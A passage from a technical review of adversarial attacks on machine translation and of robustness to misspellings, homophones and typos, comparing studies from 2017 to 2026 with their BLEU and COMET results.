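Whether TransFool passes the 2019 threshold depends on the measures used. Its translations lost 23% of their chrF. With that loss as $d$ and the sentence encoder's 0.85 as the source similarity, $S$ is 1.08. Replacing the 0.85 with the human rating of 67.8, treated as 0.68, lowers $S$ to 0.91. Keeping the human rating but using the 57% loss in BLEU for $d$ raises $S$ to 1.25.

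### A similarity threshold that does not hold

TransFool needs a translation model's gradients, or at least those of a similar model. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker sees only the output. Its attack starts with 50 texts and the victim model's outputs for them, converts both to embeddings and sorts the results into three clusters. It then trains a small classifier to predict the cluster from the text. For each new sentence, it finds the words that most affect the classifier's decision, replaces them one by one with synonyms that move the sentence towards the most distant cluster, and sends only the finished sentence to the victim model.

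Wang and colleagues measure similarity as the cosine between sentence embeddings from a version of the language model T5. Their method replaces words until the classifier's prediction changes or similarity falls to 0.94 or lower, then returns the sentence at which it stopped. If similarity ended the search, that sentence is already at or below the threshold, so 0.94 is not a lower bound on the similarity of the sentences returned.

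The results on commercial translation services suggest that this happened often. The table gives the version of the attack that sends a single altered sentence to the service:

| Service | English-French: loss in BLEU | Similarity | English-Chinese: loss in BLEU | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23% | 0.878 | 41% | 0.868 |
| Alibaba | 41% | 0.881 | 57% | 0.866 |
| Baidu | 40% | 0.879 | 57% | 0.873 |

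All the average similarities are well below 0.94. Trying five altered sentences and keeping the best increased the losses, for example to 27% for Google's English-French translations and 47% for its English-Chinese ones.

The paper reports no human ratings of the altered sentences, so it isn't clear how many kept their meaning. Synonyms are safer replacements than neighbours, but they often differ in strength or fit only some contexts. In the paper's illustration, "abhor" replaces "hate". Translating "abhor" with a stronger French word would be correct but would still lower BLEU.

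The comparison with TransFool also suggests that such losses are not fixed properties of an attack. Sadrizadeh and colleagues reported that TransFool reduced BLEU by 55% on Google's English-French service, but Wang and colleagues later measured a 21% reduction. The two teams used different test sentences, and Google may have improved its system between the studies.

Thresholds from different papers are also hard to compare. Each encoder spreads its scores differently, so a cosine of 0.7 on one may be stricter than 0.8 on another. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers that detect sentiment in Bangla texts and required a cosine of at least 0.7 from the multilingual encoder LaBSE. Their word-swapping attack could also change at most 20% of the words. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) replaces the encoder with a large language model that rates similarity from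 1 to 10. The attacker still sets the cut-off, and a higher one makes the altered text more faithful but the attack less likely to succeed.

### Rewriting whole sentences

In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to rewrite English sentences to be harder to translate, rather than only replacing words. They wanted difficult test sentences because current systems do too well on the existing ones.

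The training method, GRPO, has the model write several versions of each sentence, scores them, and makes the better-scoring versions more likely. The score rewards difficulty, correct grammar, a length close to the original's and similarity in meaning. For similarity, a version gains 0.5 points if the cosine between its sentence embedding and the original's is at least 0.70 and loses 0.5 otherwise, and the result is multiplied by a weight of 0.8.

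Zogaj and colleagues first tried a reward that kept rising with similarity, but the model made only minimal edits and its training broke down earlier. They describe the final reward mainly as a safeguard against degenerate output and say that faithfulness to the original was not an explicit objective.

The weights make this safeguard weak. A rewrite that fails the similarity test loses 0.8 points in total. The difficulty reward is five times the fall in estimated translation quality, up to a limit of 2 points, so a rewrite can make up for failing the test by lowering estimated quality by an additional 0.16. This is a realistic amount, since the final model lowered estimated quality on its training sentences by 0.15 on average, from 0.63 to 0.48.

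In one example, the original sentence accuses Meghan, the Duchess of Sussex, of trying to "flog poshness to the little people". The rewrite has her "slumming it with the common folk", which changes the accusation from selling luxury to ordinary people to mixing with them. In another, a prediction that Guinness "loses its cool" is rewritten as "gets its mojo whacked", which is closer in meaning but much stranger. With further training, the model collapsed into repeating "high-five", so the researchers chose an earlier version.

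These changes do less harm here than they would in TransFool because the study does not use the old references. It estimates quality with CometKiwi, a model that compares a translation with the sentence given to the translation system. If a rewrite changes "he" to "she", the correct translation is the one with "she". This avoids the problem that has affected worst-case definitions since 2019, but the result then depends on how well CometKiwi judges unusual sentences.

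A human evaluation supports the claim that the rewrites are harder to translate. Ten native speakers of German rated sentences and their German translations on a scale from 1 to 100, although the training had used only Italian translations:

| | Grammar | Naturalness | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 69.75 | 67.10 | 56.51 |
| Rewrites before training | 74.79 | 64.43 | 57.56 |
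| Rewrites after training | 67.13 | 60.01 | 41.29 |

Translation quality fell by 15 points, far more than grammar or naturalness did. Asking the untrained language model for difficult rewrites had no such effect. The trained model's less natural rewrites were not clearly the ones with the worst translations, so awkward English probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

The raters did not judge whether the rewrites kept the meaning of the originals. This matters little for a test set, as long as someone writes new references or scores the translations without references. But a training method like AST reuses the original reference for every altered sentence, so training on these rewrites would often teach the model a wrong translation.

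## Natural noise and larger models, 2018 to 2026

Cheng and colleagues wanted AST to protect translation models from misspellings, typos and speech recognition errors, but in 2018 they tested it only on random changes to words. Real mistakes follow patterns. Some German writers spell *Tut* as *Tud* because they sound alike, and a hurried typist leaves out a letter or hits the key next to the right one. Researchers at first disagreed about whether training with artificial noise helps with such mistakes. By 2024, some large models could handle many of them without such training.

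### Misspellings from real writers

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, collected real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories and from texts by language learners. They then replaced every word in the test sentences that had a recorded misspelling with a misspelled version. This changed 40 to 51% of the words, depending on the language.

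All three translation systems tested did badly. The German-to-English BLEU score of one of them, Nematus, which splits words into pieces, fell from 34.22 to 10.68 on real misspellings, and to 0.61 when one letter in every word was replaced by one from a neighbouring key. On the German misspellings, Google Translate fell from 38.7 to 18.6, and running a spell checker first raised its score only to 25.0.

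Belinkov and Bisk then trained a model that builds each word's vector from its letters, using various kinds of noisy text. The results for German to English were:

| Training text | Clean | Keyboard typos | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Keyboard typos | 32.87 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Scrambled letters and keyboard typos | 32.03 | 31.23 | 15.59 |
| Real misspellings | 25.79 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
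| All three kinds | 31.29 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Training on artificial noise hardly helped translation models handle real misspellings. In a sample of about 40 of the German errors, 34% were phonetic and 32% were missing letters, and the artificial noise imitated neither type.

Training on real misspellings seemed to work very well, but the model could have memorized many of them, because the training and test errors came from the same table, which averaged only 2.5 misspellings for each German word it covered. The training also lowered the BLEU score on clean text by 9 points.

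### Random letters that help with real mistakes

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, used the same kinds of real misspellings and came to the opposite conclusion. They trained a transformer that also reads letters on about 200,000 sentence pairs per language. Each training word had a 60% chance of staying intact and a 10% chance each of losing a letter, gaining one, having one replaced or having two neighbouring letters swapped. The noise was new on every pass through the data, whereas Belinkov and Bisk had made one fixed noisy copy. The table adds the share of BLEU lost, calculated from their scores for translation into English:

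| Source | Words misspelt | Ordinary training | Training with random letter noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | None | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| | 10% | 27.93 (18% lost) | 31.32 (7% lost) |
| | 39% | 12.49 (63% lost) | 23.34 (30% lost) |
| French | None | 39.61 | 39.94 |
| | 13% | 30.48 (23% lost) | 34.07 (15% lost) |
| | 54% | 11.48 (71% lost) | 19.43 (51% lost) |
| Czech | None | 27.48 | 27.09 |
| | 6% | 24.31 (12% lost) | 24.91 (8% lost) |
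| | 25% | 16.64 (39% lost) | 18.91 (30% lost) |

Training on the noise made the models more resistant to noise in all three languages and changed the clean scores by less than a point. Most of the improvement came from deleting letters. On the heaviest German noise, leaving deletion out of the mix lowered the score from 23.34 to 14.96, while leaving out swaps lowered it by only 0.27 points. Belinkov and Bisk had used swaps, scrambling and neighbouring keys but no deletions or insertions, which probably explains most of the disagreement with their results. Fresh noise and a large share of intact words can't explain much of it, because the mix without deletion had both and still gained only 2.5 points over ordinary training.

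Karpukhin and colleagues also divided the real misspellings into two parts, trained a model on one and tested it on the other. The model behaved much like one trained without noise. This supports the suspicion that Belinkov and Bisk's model had memorised particular misspellings, whereas random noise is harder to memorise because it varies endlessly.

How much the noise helped depended partly on how well it covered the real errors. A single deletion, insertion, replacement or swap accounts for 66% of the German errors and 36% of the French ones. Training with noise recovered 50 to 54% of the BLEU lost in German and 28 to 39% in French. In Czech it recovered only 19 to 21%, even though the noise covered 55% of the errors. Most of the Czech errors covered were replaced letters, and the writers confuse particular letters, such as *z* and *s*, in a way that random replacement rarely imitates.

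The largest gains came at error rates far above those of most real text. The preprint by Karpukhin and colleagues includes a test at lower rates. Training with noise raised BLEU by 0.22 for German, with 2.4% of words misspelt, and by 1.15 for French, with 3.3% misspelt, but lowered it by 0.12 for Czech, with 1.6% misspelt. By one estimate, 2.18% of the English words in MTNT, a set of Reddit posts with professional translations, are misspelt. On this set, noise training lowered the English-to-French score from 21.1 to 20.6 and raised the French-to-English score from 23.6 to 24.1.

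Reddit posts are also hard to translate because of features such as slang, new names and emoticons. A French writer may deliberately shorten *catholique* to *catho*, for example, and dropping random letters will rarely produce that form. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) therefore used noise modelled on social media, and recovered part of the lost quality. According to Karpukhin and colleagues, this noise included randomly inserted emoticons and swear words, and that paper did not measure the effect of its spelling noise separately.

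### Words that sound the same

Speech recognition errors are different because they are usually real words. In Chinese, "deep affection" and "application" are both pronounced roughly *shenqing*. When a recogniser confused them, a translation model turned "This gift is full of affection" into "This gift contains an application". Cheng and colleagues had suggested training on such homophones as future work for AST, and Li, Xue and colleagues tried it the same year in *Improving the Robustness of Speech Translation* (2018).

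They used AST's noisy loss without its discriminator and trained a transformer on 9.3 million Chinese-English sentence pairs. During training they replaced random characters, comparing several ways of choosing the replacement. For testing, they put one, two or three homophones into each sentence. These are the results at the best replacement rate for each method:

| Replacement in training | Clean BLEU | Average BLEU with homophones |
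|---|---|---|
| None | 22.62 | 19.76 (13% lost) |
| Any character, 20% replaced | 23.26 | 21.01 (10% lost) |
| Any character, common ones more often, 10% replaced | 23.21 | 22.19 (4% lost) |
| Homophones, 30% replaced | 23.07 | 22.48 (3% lost) |

Training with homophone replacements raised BLEU on the noisy sentences by 2.72 points. Uniform replacement, the closest to AST's printed formula, gained less than half as much. Choosing common characters regardless of sound gained 2.43 points, and the two methods scored almost the same when they replaced 10% of the characters (22.19 and 22.17). Sound mattered at higher rates, since homophones still worked well with 30% replaced, while common characters fell to 20.75.

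Adding each character's pronunciation to its embedding raised the noisy average to 22.88. This makes sense for speech because the recogniser often outputs the wrong character with the right pronunciation.

A larger training set did not make the ordinary model less sensitive to homophones. When Li and colleagues trained it on about 80 million sentence pairs, its score on clean text rose from 22.62 to 26.30, but with three homophones per sentence it lost 22% of its score, compared with 17% for the model trained on the smaller set. The model trained with homophones and pronunciations lost only 2% with the larger set.

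Li and colleagues simulated all the test errors and left a test on a real speech translation system to future work. Qiao Cheng and colleagues partly filled this gap in 2019 with experiments on real automatic transcripts, in which training on recognition errors helped far more than AST's Gaussian noise did.

### From one language to another

Many translation models handle several languages at once, so training with noise in one language might make them more robust to noise in the others. Pan, Supryadi and Xiong (2023), in *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?*, added noise to only one language pair in a multilingual transformer's training data and tested all pairs on noisy text. They used character noise (inserted, deleted, replaced and swapped letters) and word noise (the same four changes to whole words), each affecting about a tenth of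 the words.

When the noisy pair was English to French, English-to-German BLEU under character noise rose from 16.6 to 22.2. This is weak evidence of transfer between languages, because the source language is English in both cases and the same encoder processes it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the reverse direction, with different source languages and English as the target, more informative. The shares of BLEU lost below are calculated from their scores. Only the French source text had noise in training:

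| Source language | Character noise: ordinary training | Character noise: noise in French | Word noise: ordinary training | Word noise: noise in French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 42% | 9% | 35% | 14% |
| German | 35% | 29% | 31% | 27% |
| Spanish | 34% | 27% | 30% | 24% |
| Arabic | 29% | 22% | 28% | 19% |
| Japanese | 12% | 9% | 33% | 20% |
| Chinese | 4% | 3% | 28% | 17% |

Resistance learned from noise in French carries over to other languages, though they benefit much less than French does. Pan and colleagues conclude that resistance to character noise transfers more readily between related languages, and resistance to word noise between distant ones. The table supports the claim about word noise better than the claim about character noise. Character noise in French helped Arabic as much as it helped German or Spanish. The gain for Chinese was small, but there was little to recover.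 The model trained with French noise regained 0.7 of the 0.8 BLEU that the ordinary model lost on the noisy test.

The training and test noise came from the same software, so these experiments don't show whether resistance to real mistakes would transfer in the same way.

### Large models without noise training

The models discussed so far in this section were small by current standards, and their makers trained most of them on clean text from a few sources. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared such models with larger ones:

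- OPUS models, which are ordinary transformers for one language pair, with 74 to 235 million parameters in the main noise tests.
- NLLB, an encoder-decoder model for 202 languages, with 3.3 billion parameters.
- Tower, a language model with 7 billion parameters, adapted for translation.
- GPT-3.5, OpenAI's commercial language model, whose size and training data are not public.

None of the three kinds of open model was trained specifically for robustness. The tests covered translation in both directions between English and each of German, French, Korean and Portuguese. Peters and Martins altered between 10% and 100% of the source words by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter, doubling a letter or replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key. They used each language's keyboard layout and split Korean characters into individual keystrokes.

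They scored the translations with COMET, a learned measure that compares a translation with the source and a reference. COMET received the clean source, so a system gained nothing by faithfully translating the typo. For each system and kind of noise, they fitted a straight line to the fall in score:

$$\text{COMET}(p) - \text{COMET}(0) \approx s\,p$$

Here $p$ is the share of altered words and the slope $s$ is the estimated change in score if every word has an error. A slope closer to zero means more resistance. The results for English to French were:

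| System | Clean COMET | Swapped letters | Deleted letter | Doubled letter | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.74 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
| NLLB | 88.11 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower | 88.79 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

The four systems are within about one point of each other on clean text, yet their slopes for swapped letters range from −4.5 to −71. OPUS was also the most sensitive system in every other language pair and for every kind of noise. Peters and Martins used published models without adjusting them to equal clean quality, but the models' clean scores were within 3 points of each other in seven of the eight directions. They measured each fall from the model's own clean score. The closest match is French to English, where OPUS scored 89.21 and NLLB 89.25 on clean text. Their slopes under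 swapped letters were −66.0 and −20.8, so better translation of clean text can't explain the difference in resistance.

The slopes mostly describe very noisy text. In a line fitted through zero, each noise level $p$ is weighted in proportion to $p^2$. If the levels were 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, levels of 50% and above would have 92% of the weight, although few people write messages with typos in half the words.

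Peters and Martins also tested real text. On English-to-French translation of Reddit posts from the MTNT dataset, GPT-3.5 scored 81.33 COMET, Tower 80.65, NLLB 79.20 and OPUS 77.51. The posts have no cleaned version to compare against, so higher scores could reflect resistance to noise or better knowledge of slang.

MultiLexNorm, a collection of mostly tweets, includes versions cleaned by people. In the three languages used, 7 to 9% of the words are noisy. Since there are no reference translations, Peters and Martins translated both the noisy and the clean tweets and used CometKiwi to estimate the quality of each translation against the clean source. They measured the quality lost to noise as the clean tweet's estimate minus the noisy tweet's. From English to German, the loss was 6.54 points for OPUS, 2.73 for NLLB, 1.74 for Tower and 1.15 for GPT-3.5. The order was the same in the other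 three directions, but the gaps were sometimes much smaller. From Spanish to English, for example, OPUS lost 2.80 points and NLLB 2.39.

The results on real tweets are the study's best evidence that large models handle real noise better. They also suggest that the artificial typos exaggerate the advantage. OPUS lost about 6 times as much as GPT-3.5 on the tweets, but its English-to-German slope under swapped letters was 19 times as steep.

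A separate spelling corrector can also help a small model handle noise. When at least half of the English words had errors, a corrector based on the language model mT5 raised the OPUS model's COMET score by more than 40 points for some kinds of noise. On clean text, it lowered the score by at most 0.11 points. It slightly worsened GPT-3.5's translations, which already had little room for improvement. On Reddit posts, correction lowered every system's average score by at least one point because the posts had few spelling errors and the corrector introduced mistakes.

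### Size, tokenisation or noisy data

Large models differ from OPUS in many ways, so Peters and Martins could rule out only the simplest explanations for the large models' robustness. Size and the number of languages are not enough to make a model robust. Swapped letters hurt M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, nearly as much as they hurt OPUS, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB did almost as well as the 3.3-billion version. Size may still help when other things are equal.

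The way a model splits words into pieces may also contribute to the differences in robustness, but it can't account for the models' ranking. A typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments, and this affects the OPUS vocabulary most. With a wrong key in every word, the average number of pieces per English word rose from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS, from 1.40 to 2.20 for NLLB and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. The increase was larger for GPT-3.5 than for NLLB, but GPT-3.5 was still far more resistant to typos. In Korean, swapped letters left Tower's pieces much closer to the originals than NLLB's, yet Tower lost slightly more quality in translating from Korean.

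One possible explanation is that the large models' training data contained many typos, together with enough context to work out the intended words. This is plausible for text from the web, but the study did not vary the training data. Testing it would require training the same model on text with and without its spelling errors. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, may also matter. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares optimisers on a fixed set of texts with artificial typos, but it measures how well the models predict text, not how well they translate.

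Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, found a similarly loose connection between size and robustness. They tested nine language models on three classification tasks, mostly with misspellings from Wikipedia. The largest mT5 model (13 billion parameters) lost an average of 2.27 percentage points, and the smallest (300 million) lost 2.47. BLOOM, with 7 billion parameters, lost 4.27, more than a model with 179 million. The researchers suspect that mT5 did well because it trained on far more text, but they did not test this either.

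*From SALAMANDRA to SALAMANDRATA* (Garcia Gilabert, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter translation model before and after instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. The two versions had the same size, tokenisation and pretraining data. The paper repeated Peters and Martins' test from English to Spanish with swapped, doubled and deleted letters. At the highest noise level, the tuned version's relative loss in BLEU was smaller by 17.6 percentage points for swaps, 20.6 for doubled letters and 18.3 for deletions.

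Instruction tuning does not always have this effect. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open language models on five tasks, including translation, with typos based on each language's keyboard. The tuned models did better on clean text but often lost at least as much performance under noise as the untuned ones. The results may differ because these were general-purpose models tested mostly on tasks other than translation, whereas SalamandraTA's tuning concentrated on translation.

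Zhao and colleagues also found that typos harmed translation from English less than translation into English. The typos were in the source text, so the difference is probably because the models had trained on much more English. Peters and Martins' results for swapped letters show the same pattern in Tower, with slopes of −17 to −19 from English and −26 to −29 into English.

Their comparison of typos from different sources is a reason not to rely on simulated ones. When the share of words with errors rose from 10% to 70%, the translation score of one Gemma model with 4 billion parameters fell by 16% with simulated keyboard typos and by 36% with errors from Wikipedia's edit history. However, some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one that has a different meaning. These are not typos, and no translator could be expected to undo them.

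### Training large models on noisy text

Noise training can still improve a large language model, but it must be adjusted so that the model does not learn to write typos. AST adds noise to the source and keeps the target clean. An ordinary language model learns to continue a text, so training it on noisy text would also teach it to reproduce the noise. In *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts Makes Decoder-based Language Models Robust*, Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2025) continue a model's training on text with altered letters but do not train it to predict the altered words.

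Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, used a similar procedure on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to see whether noise in standard German, Italian and Arabic would prepare it for dialects. They left half of the documents clean and included the control that the AST paper lacked, a model that continued training for just as long on clean text only. They tested classification and labelling tasks, not translation. The averages over nine combinations of language and task, calculated from their results, were:

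| Further training | Average score on dialects |
|---|---|
| None | 48.6 |
| Clean text | 51.4 |
| Random word pieces replaced | 51.4 |
| Letters altered | 52.9 |

Training on clean text alone gave about two thirds of the gain that came from training on text with altered letters. Randomly replacing up to 5% of the word pieces, the closest counterpart to word-level AST, gave no further gain over clean text on average. Llama 2 had been trained mostly on English, so more text in the other three languages would help even without noise.

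Training on text with altered letters also made the model's internal vectors for a standard sentence and its dialect version more similar, and performance improved most where this similarity grew most (a correlation of 0.81). AST's discriminator was meant to produce this effect, but here it came from training on noisy text alone.

### Random typos and chosen words

Most of these tests use random or naturally occurring errors, so they do not show whether a model resists word changes chosen to do harm. Suppose a sentence allows 500 different typos and five of them ruin its translation. A random typo will ruin it 1% of the time, which hardly affects an average score, but an attacker who can try all 500 will always succeed. Training on random edits protected Ebrahimi and colleagues' character-level model well against such edits, but much less against a further round of edits chosen by gradient.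 *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* states this limit for its own benchmark, which uses the same typos for every model and does not search for the ones that harm each model most.

Typos are also easier to recognise as mistakes. *Flim* is not an English word, so a model trained on enough English can infer "film" from the spelling and the context. Replacing "film" with "firm" leaves a sentence of real words, and a careful translator may have good reason to translate "firm". Peters and Martins altered only letters in their controlled tests, so their results do not show how well large models handle wrong words, even random ones such as the homophones that Li and colleagues' model could not handle after training on 80 million sentence pairs. The attacks that still lowered the BLEU scores of Google, Alibaba and Baidu in 2025 also used real words, in their case chosen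 synonyms.

The direct tests of translation under noise also do not include the strongest current systems. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the open models tested have at most 13 billion parameters. Newer systems probably cope with typos at least as well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) examines errors that arise when software converts typed sounds into Japanese characters, which are closer to homophone errors, but it measures accuracy on language tasks other than translation.
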